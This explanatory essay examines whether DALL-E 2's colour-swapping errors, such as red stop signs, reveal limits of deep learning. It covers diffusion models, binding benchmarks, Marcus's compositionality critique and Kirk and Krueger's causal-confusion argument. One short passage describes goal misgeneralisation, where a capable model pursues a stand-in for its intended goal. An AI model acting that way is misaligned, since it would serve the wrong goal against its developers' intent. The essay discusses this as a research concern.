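# Do colour-swapping errors in AI image generators show limits on future AI systems?

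## The stop-sign prompt and what is in dispute

A text-to-image generator is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. DALL-E 2, which the American company OpenAI announced in April 2022, was among the first to draw convincing pictures of almost anything a user could describe. But when users named two objects and gave each its own colour, it often put a colour in the wrong place. People who study AI have argued since then over whether such mistakes show anything about AI systems in general, and future ones in particular.

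On 20 June 2022 two machine-learning researchers, Robert Kirk and David Krueger, published a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. They showed ten pictures that DALL-E 2 had made for the prompt "a green stop sign in a field of red flowers", and in eight of them the stop sign was red. They suggested that this was possibly because nearly all the stop signs in the training pictures are red, and that the word "red" elsewhere in the prompt may have strengthened the effect. Their post was about causal confusion, in which a model mistakes things that merely occur together for cause and effect. They presented the pictures as a possible symptom of a flaw that could also hold back much larger systems.

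A commenter replied that the pictures did not lower their estimate of "a maximally capable AI using modern techniques and equipment" at all. The commenter blamed the way OpenAI had trained one component of DALL-E 2 and expected a small change in that training to fix the problem. They thought the example was worthless for forecasting what later models could do.

Nobody in this exchange denied that the signs were red. The dispute is about how far the failure extends beyond DALL-E 2. To follow it, readers need a rough idea of how such a program works and which of several similar mistakes a red stop sign is an example of.

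### From prompt to picture

Generators of this period have two main parts. The first, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. It splits the prompt into short pieces, mostly whole words, and passes them through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. The network produces one or more long lists of numbers, which are similar for prompts with similar meanings. The second part generates the picture using only these lists. If the lists for "green sign, red flowers" and "red sign, green flowers" are nearly the same, the pictures will probably be hard to tell apart too.

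The other part is the diffusion model, which does the drawing. Developers train it by spoiling pictures on purpose. They take a captioned picture x₀ and mix it with random noise ε, which looks like the static on an untuned television:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ sets the mixture. Near 1 it leaves the picture almost clean, and near 0 it leaves almost nothing except static. The network receives the spoiled picture xₜ, the step t and the encoded caption c, and it has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network so as to shrink the squared error

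‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε̂ is the network's prediction, averaged over a great many pictures, captions and levels of noise. A caption helps in guessing what lies under the static, so the network comes to rely on it.

To make a new picture the program starts from pure static with no picture underneath. The network predicts the noise, the program takes some of it away, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times, until an image is left. Many generators also strengthen the pull of the prompt. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the program moves further in the direction in which the two differ:

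ε̂(guided) = ε̂(no prompt) + w · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)], with w greater than 1

The prediction without a prompt reflects only what pictures in the training data tend to look like. The user's prompt and the training data therefore both influence every patch of the image. When a blurred octagon begins to emerge from the noise, the prompt pushes its colour towards green, while the training data push it towards red.

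DALL-E 2 had one more stage. OpenAI built the system on the representations of CLIP, its 2021 model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turned the prompt into numbers, a second network converted those into CLIP's numbers for a suitable image, and a diffusion model drew a picture from the result. All three steps had to preserve the link between "green" and "stop sign".

### Which mistake a red stop sign is

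The meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they fit together. "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" use the same three words for different scenes. This property is called compositionality, and researchers on image generation also use the word for a program's ability to respect it. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 8,000 prompts for training and testing generators, defines it as the ability to compose different concepts into a complex and coherent scene. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander called it "combining different pieces accurately" and said that DALL-E 2 was bad at it. He had asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. Most of the shapes and colours appeared, and the sphere was on top of the cube more often than chance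 would predict, but the overall arrangement was wrong.

Attribute binding, one part of this ability, means giving each property in the prompt to the object it describes. Huang and colleagues test it with colours, shapes and textures, separately from getting the relations between objects right, drawing the right number of objects, and handling prompts that combine several demands. The stop-sign prompt mainly tests colour binding, since placing a sign among flowers is fairly easy.

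Binding can go wrong in several ways. In an attribute swap, all the objects and properties appear, but the properties are on the wrong objects. Huang and colleagues give the example of a room with blue curtains and a yellow chair, which a generator might draw with yellow curtains and a blue chair. In attribute leakage, a property meant for one object also appears on another, as when a user asks for a green bench and a red car and both come out red. In an omission, something the user asked for is missing, as when the same request produces a green bench and an empty road.

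Prior override is an error in which an object keeps its usual look although the user asked for a different one. In statistics, a prior is what one expects before looking at the case in hand. For an image generator, it amounts to how things mostly look in the training pictures. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* is an early user's account of trials with the program. The user wanted a dress made of Kermit the Frog plushies, on a mannequin in a shop, and repeatedly got a Kermit plushie wearing a dress. The same user spent at least half an hour trying to get a woman whose eyes, and nothing else, were full of stars, and never quite managed it. DALL-E 2 could hardly spell, but it could consistently write "STOP" as long as the word was on a stop sign, an object for which it had learned a very strong prior.

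A red stop sign fits more than one of these descriptions, so Kirk and Krueger's prompt is a somewhat ambiguous test. If the flowers come out green, the picture shows a swap. If the flowers are red as well, the sign may be red because stop signs usually are, or because the colour leaked from the flowers, and the picture looks the same in both cases. One could also call this an omission, because green is missing from the picture. Kirk and Krueger's own guess includes both the redness of stop signs in the training data and the presence of the word "red" in the prompt. Changing one thing at a time would help to separate these causes. If a prompt for a green stop sign in a field of white flowers still produces a red sign, that points to prior override. If a green balloon among red flowers comes out red, that points to leakage, because balloons have no usual colour.

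Many of the prompts in *T2I-CompBench++* avoid this problem because they concern benches, cars and vases, which come in any colour. Alexander's spheres and cubes do too, and DALL-E 2 still misplaced them, so strong associations with particular objects cannot account for all of its trouble with composition. Huang and colleagues deliberately keep some prompts that break physical laws. They also divide each set of 300 binding tests into 200 prompts whose adjective-noun pairings occur in the benchmark's training prompts and 100 whose pairings do not. A generator that had only memorised common scenes should do worse on the unfamiliar pairings, and that failure is closer to what worried Kirk and Krueger than a simple mix-up between a bench and a car.

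Checking such pictures only for green, red, a bench and a car would miss a swap of the two colours. Huang and colleagues similarly find that the usual automatic scores, one of which uses CLIP to measure how well a whole picture fits a whole prompt, do poorly on compositional prompts. For colour, shape and texture, they instead use a question-answering model that checks each object-property pair separately.

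### Four meanings of "a limit"

Someone who says the red stop signs show a limit may be making any of four claims, ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. This model fails. DALL-E 2, given this prompt, usually draws a red sign.
2. This training recipe fails. Any generator that developers train as OpenAI trained DALL-E 2, with CLIP as its foundation, will tend to make the same mistake.
3. The approach fails however far developers scale it. Here the approach is something much broader than DALL-E 2: large neural networks that learn from a fixed collection of data by reducing a simple measure of error. On this claim bigger networks, more data and more computing power would leave the fault in place.
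4. No system within the ceiling of present techniques can succeed. The ceiling is what the most capable system that anyone could build with currently known methods and hardware could do, whether or not anyone has built it.

The claim about the ceiling implies the others, because it covers DALL-E 2, its recipe and the scaling of networks on fixed data. The narrower claims don't imply the broader ones. Eight red signs out of ten are direct evidence about DALL-E 2, but each broader claim needs a further premise about what caused them. Different evidence would also refute different claims. For example, a generator with a different recipe that reliably drew the sign green would refute the claim about the ceiling, at least for this task, but would not affect the claim about DALL-E 2's recipe.

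Kirk and Krueger called the problem a "potential flaw or limitation" of scaling, by which they meant using more data, more computing power and larger networks while keeping the training simple and the dataset fixed. They gave a statistical argument that more data, even more varied data, would not remove the problem, but they did not say that nothing known in 2022 could. They discussed possible remedies, including fine-tuning (a shorter round of training that follows the main one and often draws on human judgements) and training that continues while the system acts in the world. They considered whether fine-tuning can correct what the main training got wrong to be the most important and most uncertain open question, so they left the claim about the ceiling open.

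The commenter granted that DALL-E 2 fails and blamed its recipe, which comes close to endorsing the claim about the recipe. But the commenter disputed that the pictures show any limit on future AI systems. They also disputed the claim about the approach, though less explicitly, since a generator with their small change to CLIP's training would still be a large network learning from a fixed collection of data. These objections concern only the evidence, so a person could doubt for some unrelated reason that present techniques can achieve much and still agree that these pictures don't support that view.

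The commenter rejected a conclusion about the best possible system that Kirk and Krueger had not drawn. They do disagree about the cause of the red signs. The commenter thinks it is specific to the way OpenAI trained CLIP, while Kirk and Krueger think it may be common to anything that learns from fixed data.

The word "fails" is also ambiguous. It can mean failing to draw what the user asked for, or something much wider. Kirk and Krueger were concerned with the wider sense. They thought causal confusion was likely to keep scaled-up systems from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to keep them from understanding those concepts, and less likely still to keep them from being highly competent. The commenter was also talking about capable AI in general. A generator that drew every stop sign in the right colour would settle the narrow question but leave much of the wider one open.

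## The case that these failures show a limit of the approach

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, made the best-known case that errors like the red stop signs show a limit. He wrote little about colours themselves, but saw a misplaced colour as one symptom of poor compositionality. Another was an image of an astronaut riding a horse when the user had asked for a horse riding an astronaut. Together, his 2022 essays argue that general intelligence requires compositionality, that neural networks trained on large collections of data fail at it in the same ways from one model to the next, and that newer models that get the old prompts right still fail on new prompts of the same kind. Marcus concluded that larger networks and more data would not be enough, and that AI needed a different architecture, or basic design.

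### Compositionality as the test of intelligence

In March 2022, a month before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. All the generators in this dispute depend on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Marcus later told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason about as broadly as a person. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he explained that by the wall he meant compositionality above all.

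The complaint is much older than image generators. Marcus traces it to a critique of neural networks that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published about 35 years earlier. In his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that hidden layers (layers between a network's input and its output) had not solved the problem, although researchers had greeted them as a major advance in the 1980s. A weakness that has lasted this long looks more like a limit of the approach than an oversight in one product.

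Even some of Marcus's opponents accept that the ability matters. Marcus says that Paul Smolensky, who had argued against Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1988, agreed with him at a 2022 workshop that the problem was still critical and unsolved. It is less clear how much of the ability general intelligence needs. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Scott Alexander reported that he had put Marcus's test questions for language models to a five-year-old. She got 73% right, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-3. The questions tested practical reasoning, not grammar, but the results suggest that a mind can do badly on such tests without having the wrong basic design.

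### A horse on an astronaut

In May 2022 Google announced its own generator, Imagen, and claimed that it had a deep understanding of language. Imagen drew astronauts riding horses at least as well as DALL-E 2 did. In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022) Marcus discussed four pictures that Imagen had made when someone asked for a horse riding an astronaut, all of which were wrong.

Other researchers offered excuses for Imagen. They suggested that it might have been trained on the wrong pictures or on poor captions, that it might have learned which arrangements of horses and people are normal, or that it might have had enough common sense to reject the idea. Most of these explanations amount to what the previous section called prior override. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw the scene by rewording the request.

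Marcus thought this ruled out all the excuses, because Imagen could draw a horse on an astronaut and so the fault had to lie in the connection between language and images. He also questioned the successes. A program that only picks up "astronaut", "horse" and "riding" and draws them in their usual arrangement will get the common request right and the reversed one wrong, as Imagen did. On this view, even the famous picture of an astronaut on horseback is no evidence that the program understood the sentence.

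Neyshabur's success shows that Imagen could draw the scene. A strong prior from the training pictures could still explain why the plain wording failed. The text encoder could have recorded who was riding whom, but too weakly to overcome that prior until the prompt was more explicit. So Marcus overstated his case when he wrote that the failure could have only one explanation.

He gives a more telling example from the DeWeese lab at Berkeley, whose members asked someone on the Imagen team for a picture of a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. The picture had no grey cube, and the red cone sat on a blue cube. As with Alexander's spheres and cubes, a prior about particular objects can't explain why the cylinder's colour ended up on a cube.

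Marcus admitted that Google had not let him try Imagen and that he was doing "science from the tea leaves". He expected the problem to be general because of the design these programs share. They treat a phrase as a string, a row of pieces in order. Linguists describe a phrase with a syntactic tree, which shows which words belong together. In the tree for "a green stop sign in a field of red flowers", "green" attaches to "stop sign" and "red" to "flowers". These programs have no step that works out such a tree, and Marcus thought it wishful to expect them to respect sentence structure fully without one. Still, a network might learn the same groupings in training without being programmed to, so only tests could show how much structure the programs had picked up.

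### Three tests of DALL-E 2 in 2022

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) reported one of the earliest tests in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. Ernest Davis, Marcus's regular co-author, and Scott Aaronson are computer scientists. The three wrote 14 prompts and looked at the ten pictures DALL-E 2 made for each. For 5 of the prompts, at least one picture was fully correct, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures.

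Many of the prompts made several demands at once. When asked for a flowered red basketball with a similarly patterned blue one behind it, DALL-E 2 got one picture in ten right. Another prompt asked for a donkey and an octopus holding the two ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. All ten pictures contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. Marcus and colleagues noticed that when they named two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always drew all of them. It also generally included the properties they named, though not always on the right object, which is the kind of error people had been seeing with colours. Some of the other failures had little to do with composition. For example, when asked for an old man talking to his parents, DALL-E 2 never drew two people older than the man.

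Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, used 75 simpler prompts to test 15 basic relations, some physical (such as one thing being in another) and some between agents (such as helping). They had DALL-E 2 make 1,350 pictures and asked 169 participants whether the pictures matched the prompts. Agreement that a picture matched its prompt averaged 22.2%, with 28.4% for relations between agents and 16.9% for physical ones. Even a correct picture of a spoon in a cup is weak evidence that the program understood "in", since spoons are often in cups.

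Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) chose eight grammatical phenomena, wrote five sets of prompts for each, and ran them in August and October 2022. They judged the pictures themselves and published the accuracy for every set. The averages in the table come from those figures.

| Phenomenon | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and reflexives | The man paints a picture of him / of himself | 40% |
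| Passives | The jar was broken by the man | 5% |
| Word order | The dog is chasing the man / the man is chasing the dog | about 33% |
| Coordination | The boy wears a red hat and the girl wears a blue tie | 20% |
| Comparatives | The plate has more peas than carrots | 45% |
| Negation | A tall woman without a handbag | 25% |
| Ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can supply) | The man drinks water and the woman orange juice | 25% |
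| Structural ambiguity | The man saw the boy in his car | 50% |

The overall average is about 30%, but results varied widely between prompts. When Leivada and colleagues asked for a woman eating a red apple and a man eating a green one, every picture was right, but none was right when they asked for a boy in a red hat and a girl in a blue tie. Familiarity may explain the difference, since apples are often red or green but girls seldom wear blue ties. When another prompt specified that a woman wears a blue shirt and a man does not, DALL-E 2 put the man in blue every time. This resembles attribute leakage, although the word "not" may also have contributed to the error.

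Leivada and colleagues pointed out that children understand these constructions by the age of seven at the latest, and most of them much earlier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DALL-E 2, because children in such studies usually have to show only that they understood a sentence, without drawing it. Leivada and colleagues also wrote that DALL-E 2 generally performed at or near chance. But chance is hard to define for a program that can draw anything, and scores from 0% to 100% suggest that it did much better on some prompts than on others.

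### Prompts chosen to be hard

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson said that they wrote their prompts to test suspected weaknesses and made them much harder than the ones usually showcased. They ran three candidate prompts through Google's image search to see how easily it found existing pictures, then rejected two and changed the third.

Hard prompts can show that a weakness exists, but not how often the program fails at what people normally ask of it, so 5 out of 14 is not DALL-E 2's general success rate. They are an even bigger problem for the claim that the weakness persists, because critics who test each new model at the limit of its abilities will find failures every time, even if the models are improving quickly.

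Marcus responded to this kind of criticism in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his June 2022 reply to Alexander. He denied that he and Davis had moved the goalposts, since their standards were all in their book *Rebooting AI*, which went to press in 2019, before they had heard of GPT-2. He conceded that their samples were small, but said this was because OpenAI had never given them proper access to its models. They relied on favours from people with access and didn't want to ask for too much. In the best case, he wrote, this gave them "a pretty good hunch". But he said they had published all their results, and that other people, including Alexander, had independently met the same difficulties with DALL-E 2.

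The independent reports are a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking examples, at least for DALL-E 2, but they provide less evidence about later models. Marcus and his co-authors also argued that an artist choosing from ten pictures may need only one good one, while AI for safety-critical work has to meet a much higher standard. Looking for prompts that break a system is the right way to test whether people can rely on it.

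The other two studies support a stronger reply than Marcus's own. Conwell and Ullman asked for basic relations, and most of the sentences that Leivada and colleagues used were short and plain. DALL-E 2 did badly on these as well, so the difficulty of the prompts can't be the whole explanation.

### A fixed prompt and a fixed phenomenon

In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander described a cycle in AI criticism. Someone releases a model, a critic (usually Marcus) shows that it fails at something trivial, a larger model soon succeeds, and the critic finds a slightly harder task. As evidence, Alexander listed old examples of Marcus's that newer language models could handle.

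Marcus granted that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he thought the important question was whether "the general phenomena" could be replicated, not whether the same strings of words still caused the same errors. He and Davis had sorted GPT-3's failures into categories, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He claimed that newer models still failed in every category, and he attributed the improvement mainly to larger collections of text. Developers might even have added the published examples to the training data, and outsiders couldn't check because the data was secret.

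Once a generator reliably draws the sign green for "A green stop sign in a field of red flowers", that prompt is fixed, but the phenomenon is fixed only when the generator also gives objects the colours specified in unpublished prompts, such as a blue banana beside a yellow plum or a white fire engine in front of a red church. To test for this, someone would have to write a rule for making prompts, produce new ones from it, and decide in advance what success rate would count. The test should include prompts that the older model got right. Davis observed that Alexander had retried only the ones it got wrong, so Alexander could find improvement but could not have noticed if the new model had got worse elsewhere.

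The same standard makes trouble for Marcus, because a phenomenon can become rare without disappearing. Suppose that a model handles a share p of all prompts of some kind. A critic who tries n of them will find at least one failure with probability

1 − pⁿ

provided that the failures are independent of one another. With 50 attempts, a model that is right 95% of the time will still fail at least once with a probability of about 92%. For a model that is right half the time, the probability is practically 100%. So the fact that critics can still break a model tells us very little about which of the two it is.

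Marcus offered to bet Alexander that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and if it was basically GPT-3's design with more data, they would find many failures of reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same result. The bet therefore couldn't have settled their disagreement, though a bet on the rate of failure could have.

### Vitor's claim that the problem is "AI-complete"

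Alexander had written that a slightly better language model would probably fix most of DALL-E 2's confusions. A reader using the name Vitor called this naive in a comment that Alexander reprinted. Vitor said that the central problem was the program's inability to understand meaning when this requires an internal model of the world, and that truly solving it "seems AI-complete".

The term "AI-complete" is modelled on "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for the hardest problems in a certain large class. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for every problem in the class. Similarly, a problem is AI-complete if solving it would take a machine with roughly the full range of human intelligence, so that solving it would mean solving AI as a whole. Unlike "NP-complete", the term has no agreed mathematical definition, and calling a problem AI-complete is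 usually an informed guess.

Unlike Marcus, Vitor leaves open whether neural networks can ever reliably avoid these errors, and claims only that doing so requires something close to general intelligence. If Vitor was right, the failures of 2022 showed that DALL-E 2 was not generally intelligent, though hardly anyone had claimed it was, and similar failures should continue until something close to general intelligence arrives. The claim would be wrong if a clearly narrow program learned to avoid such errors reliably.

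Similar guesses have been wrong before. As Alexander recalled, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue, which later beat a grandmaster, couldn't even play checkers. The word "truly" partly protects Vitor's guess from the same kind of failure, because a program that learned only a few known prompts would not have truly solved the problem. Alexander and Vitor agreed on a bet over five prompts. Alexander declared victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the win but denied that it showed mastery of compositionality.

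### From "fails now" to "needs a different architecture"

A failure today doesn't by itself show that a method will always fail. Alexander objected that GPT-2 did badly and the much larger GPT-3 did better, yet Marcus still concluded that no model of this kind would ever match a human. He asked why, if GPT-2 solved 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 solved 40%, some later version shouldn't solve them all. He added that Marcus could not name a kind of problem that such models would never solve.

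To fill the gap, Marcus needs either a reason why the method cannot succeed or evidence that its results on the relevant tasks have stopped improving with size. His remarks about strings and trees offer a reason, but not a proof. None of the three studies of DALL-E 2 can show a trend, because each tested a single system. Leivada and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the errors reflected a "qualitative difference" between human language processing and the principles behind current AI, not just details of implementation. They based this on the enormous amount of data OpenAI had used. But a poorly chosen text encoder or training task can also waste a great deal of data, and the errors would then be due to those design choices.

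Marcus could point to evidence beyond DALL-E 2. Imagen, from a different company, made similar mistakes. A test called Winoground gives a model two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and the model has to match them. According to Marcus, none of the many models tested did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%. His argument depends on this kind of pattern across models. However, one of those models was CLIP, the basis of DALL-E 2. Its poor result is as consistent with one bad component causing DALL-E 2's errors as with deep learning causing them.

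Marcus turned to language models for evidence of a trend. *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, his next reply to Alexander, cited a paper by 442 authors that measured how performance changes with model size on many tasks. Performance rose on some tasks but not on others, and Marcus said the wall was in the tasks that did not improve. Flat performance over a wide range of sizes is a much better reason to doubt scaling than any single failure. It can still mislead if performance on a task begins to rise only at sizes larger than anyone has tried.

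Later repeats of the image tests gave his view mixed support. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts to DALL-E 3, the successor of DALL-E 2, and again asked people to judge the pictures. Across this and their other tests, they found that models had improved notably over the previous generation but still performed well below humans, especially on scenes with more than five objects.

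In November 2024 Marcus and Davis repeated 17 of their own prompts about unusual parts of objects, such as a rabbit with four ears. ChatGPT, drawing with DALL-E 3, got 13 of them wrong in all three attempts. Marcus and Davis suggested that robustly relating language to the visual world might require altogether new approaches. Eight months later Davis reran the prompts and reported in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) that ChatGPT had improved very substantially. The prompts had been public for years, so Marcus's worry about memorised examples applies to them. The improvement alone also doesn't show whether size or a new method produced it, and a new method would fit what Marcus had said.

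People can draw different conclusions from the same failures. Aaronson had helped write the 14 prompts, yet in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) he wrote that he and Alexander were more impressed by what GPT-3 could do, while Marcus and Davis were more impressed by its blunders.

Marcus wanted a hybrid architecture, which combines neural networks with rules for manipulating symbols, as in algebra or traditional computer programs. His example was Jurassic-X, a hybrid from the company AI21 that fixed some of the errors of language models, though only to a degree. He also wrote that nobody yet knew how to build a system that derives the meaning of a whole from its parts and their syntax. Taken literally, this goes beyond a claim about scaling, because it implies that none of the techniques known in 2022 could produce this one ability.

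It is not obvious what would prove Marcus wrong about architecture. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he criticised two opponents for seeming to assume that a model stops being a hybrid if it learns to manipulate symbols by itself. He argued that how a system acquires an ability is a separate question from whether it is a hybrid. If an ordinary neural network learned to handle symbols once it was large enough, and so could compose meanings reliably, Marcus could therefore count it as the hybrid he had asked for, and Alexander could count it as a success for scaling.

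## The case from spurious correlations in fixed training data

Marcus blamed the basic design of neural networks, but Kirk and Krueger, in the post that contained the red stop signs, blamed how developers train them. Their argument would therefore also apply to a network with a quite different design. It has four steps.

1. Developers train large models to make the average error over a fixed dataset as small as possible.
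2. The dataset leaves out some of the causes at work, and a model can then reduce its error by relying on correlations that hold only in that dataset.
3. Collecting more data of the same kind leaves those correlations in place.
4. When people later use the model to act in the world, its actions create situations that the dataset did not represent, and the correlations fail.

### What training on a fixed dataset rewards

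Nearly all machine learning follows a principle called empirical risk minimisation. A developer chooses a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and adjusts the model f to reduce the average loss over the n examples in the dataset:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the model's input in example i, and yᵢ is the correct output. For a diffusion model, xᵢ is a picture with noise added, together with its caption, and yᵢ is that noise.

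This formula does not distinguish causes from coincidences. Learning any pattern that helps predict the answers in the dataset lowers the loss, whether or not the pattern holds elsewhere. A correlation between two things is spurious if neither affects the other. A model that treats such a correlation as cause and effect is causally confused.

Kirk and Krueger took the term from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Suppose the recordings show a driver and a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake when the light is on, because the two nearly always go together. It will then drive badly, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking. If the light had been out of view, the network would have had to learn from the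 road. De Haan and colleagues found that more information could make performance worse in several simulated control tasks and in realistic driving settings. Their remedy was to let the network try things out in its environment or ask the expert, neither of which is possible with a fixed dataset.

### Shorts, ice cream and sun

Kirk and Krueger's own example concerns people who wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines. A model sees what people wear and what they buy, but not the weather. Someone in shorts buys ice cream with probability 0.90 if it is sunny and 0.25 if it isn't. The best prediction for a person in shorts is therefore

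P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 · P(sun | shorts) + 0.25 · [1 − P(sun | shorts)]

In a town where 80% of shorts-wearing happens in the sun, this comes to 0.77. In a town where only 20% does, it is 0.38. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearers from both towns will estimate 0.575, which is almost 0.2 too low for the first town and almost 0.2 too high for the second. A billion more records in the same proportions would only reduce the uncertainty around 0.575.

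So including some data from the place where people will use the model is not enough. Either the whole dataset has to match that place, or each record needs a label showing which town it came from, so that the model can learn a separate figure for each one.

Kirk and Krueger's formula mistakenly weights the two cases by P(sun), the share of all days that are sunny, when the correct weight is P(sun | shorts). The two are equal only if people choose their clothes without regard to the weather, which they don't in the example. Suppose that 40% of days are sunny, and that people wear shorts on 60% of sunny days and 10% of other days. Then sunny days with shorts make up 24% of all days and other days with shorts 6%, so P(sun | shorts) is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80, and the correct prediction is 0.77. Weighting by P(sun) gives 0.51. The argument still holds, because P(sun | shorts) also differs between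 towns and can even change within one town if fashions change.

### From predicting to acting

The figure of 0.51 would be the right probability of people buying ice cream if a seller gave everyone in this town shorts and they wore them every day. Shorts would then no longer indicate sunshine. The sun would still shine on 40% of days, which gives 0.51 if nothing except the weather influences both clothing and purchases. Statisticians write this probability as P(ice cream | do(shorts)), where "do" marks something a person brings about instead of merely observing it.

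A model trained on the old records would predict that people given shorts will buy ice cream with probability 0.77, and might recommend the giveaway. But if wearing shorts doesn't make people want ice cream, they will still buy it with probability 0.51, and the seller gains nothing. Kirk and Krueger add that shorts could even slightly reduce sales, because they keep people cool.

They worried about large models because developers train them to predict static data and then use them to act. They doubted that any dataset would be broad enough to prevent surprises, especially if people want AI systems to do things people can't do themselves.

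The argument doesn't have to lead to pessimism about AI. A later essay, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, uses the same distinction to suggest that AI companies are "in some way scaling the wrong thing". It concludes that models should make further progress if they learn by predicting the results of their own interactions with users and the world. On that reading, causal confusion limits one training recipe and is weak evidence about how far present techniques can go.

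### Whether a stop sign is like a pair of shorts

The stop-sign prompt is a poor example for this argument because it includes the colour. A model that had fully minimised its error on accurately captioned pictures would draw the sign green, since those captions mention a green stop sign only when the picture shows one. In the ice cream example, by contrast, the model has no data on the weather, so even a perfect predictor would be wrong in a new town.

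The difficulty may be that pictures of objects in unusual colours are rare. If one training picture in ten million showed a green stop sign, a model that always drew stop signs red would be wrong about only that picture, and its average loss would barely change. This is also a weakness of minimising average error, but a different one, and more data might well fix it. A larger collection would contain more green stop signs, as well as green balloons and green doors from which a model could learn how "green" changes the appearance of objects in general. A later section describes experiments on rare combinations, which test this more directly.

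A similar point came up in the comments on the post, where one reader complained that empirical risk minimisation can't even get rid of spurious correlations that have counterexamples in the training data. The reader's example was Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually, but not always, appear in front of water. The reply was that more data and computing power would probably solve most problems of that kind, and that the post was about problems that would remain. A green stop sign is also a counterexample, so by that standard the pictures at the top of the post illustrate a problem that scaling should mostly fix.

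With some effort, one can find a hidden cause in the stop-sign example, which is how literally people meant the words in their captions. People who caption pictures on the web are often careless, and the data don't record which words they meant literally. Someone who types "a green stop sign" into an image generator does mean it literally. A generator trained on loose captions might therefore give colour words too little weight, however many captions it had seen. But Kirk and Krueger did not argue this, and more careful captions would be an obvious fix.

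Their general argument doesn't depend on the stop sign, which they had offered only as a possible symptom.

### What they thought was at risk

Kirk and Krueger thought causal confusion was less of a threat to high competence than to reasoning with human concepts, though the threat to competence was still worth considering. They did not predict that scaled-up models would be weak. They compared the flaw to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. That problem was also unsolved, but it seemed unlikely to stop companies from deploying the networks.

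Their ordering reflects a concern with safety. A model might learn a stand-in for the goal its developers intended, because the two always occurred together in training. If they later stopped occurring together, the model could very skilfully pursue the stand-in instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and more competence makes it worse.

In the comments, one of the two put the threat to competence more strongly, saying that scaling up static training might produce models so confused that people would not call them AGI. This is slightly at odds with the ordering in the post, where "highly competent" meant at human level or above.

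### Objections and replies

One commenter thought that models could learn about causes by reading. Training text often discusses causality, in everything from everyday remarks to academic papers, and a model that predicts such text well has to learn that correlation is not causation and that the moon causes tides. It could then reasonably guess what would happen when it began to act. The commenter said they had learned to infer causes mostly from books and papers rather than from running experiments.

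One of the post's authors replied that this was highly plausible as a claim about what models would write, though he was somewhat sceptical that they would learn it robustly with a reasonable amount of scaling, and more sceptical that it would change how they reason internally. When the commenter mentioned GPT-3's success on mathematical word problems, he answered that doing well on a particular set of problems is very different from doing mathematics reliably. He was much more optimistic about models that could use external tools such as calculators, which is a considerable concession because many language models now run code and call other programs.

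Another reader objected that people learn causality as babies, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits. The first commenter replied that this teaches basic physics but not how to untangle statistical relations among three or more variables. The modern understanding of such relations took centuries to develop, and people who haven't studied it make spurious inferences all the time.

Later research partly supports the first commenter. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues accept in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that learning without acting is "inherently limited", but they show that it can teach an agent general strategies for discovering and using causal structure. In principle, a model can learn how to experiment from records of other people's experiments, and then run its own. This helps only if the model gets a chance to experiment before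 a mistake has serious consequences.

Another commenter argued that deep networks can infer variables that nobody recorded. A network might infer that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream share an unseen cause, much as Gregor Mendel inferred the factors of heredity without observing them. An author replied that a model could generate guesses about such a variable but could never determine which was right without labels or interventions. He said Mendel had needed to intervene to make his discovery.

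For prediction, however, a good guess is often enough. Suppose that a model reads ten earlier records of shorts-wearers from the same town, and eight of them bought ice cream. That result is about 39 times as likely in the sunny town as in the cloudy one:

(0.77/0.38)⁸ · (0.23/0.62)² ≈ 39

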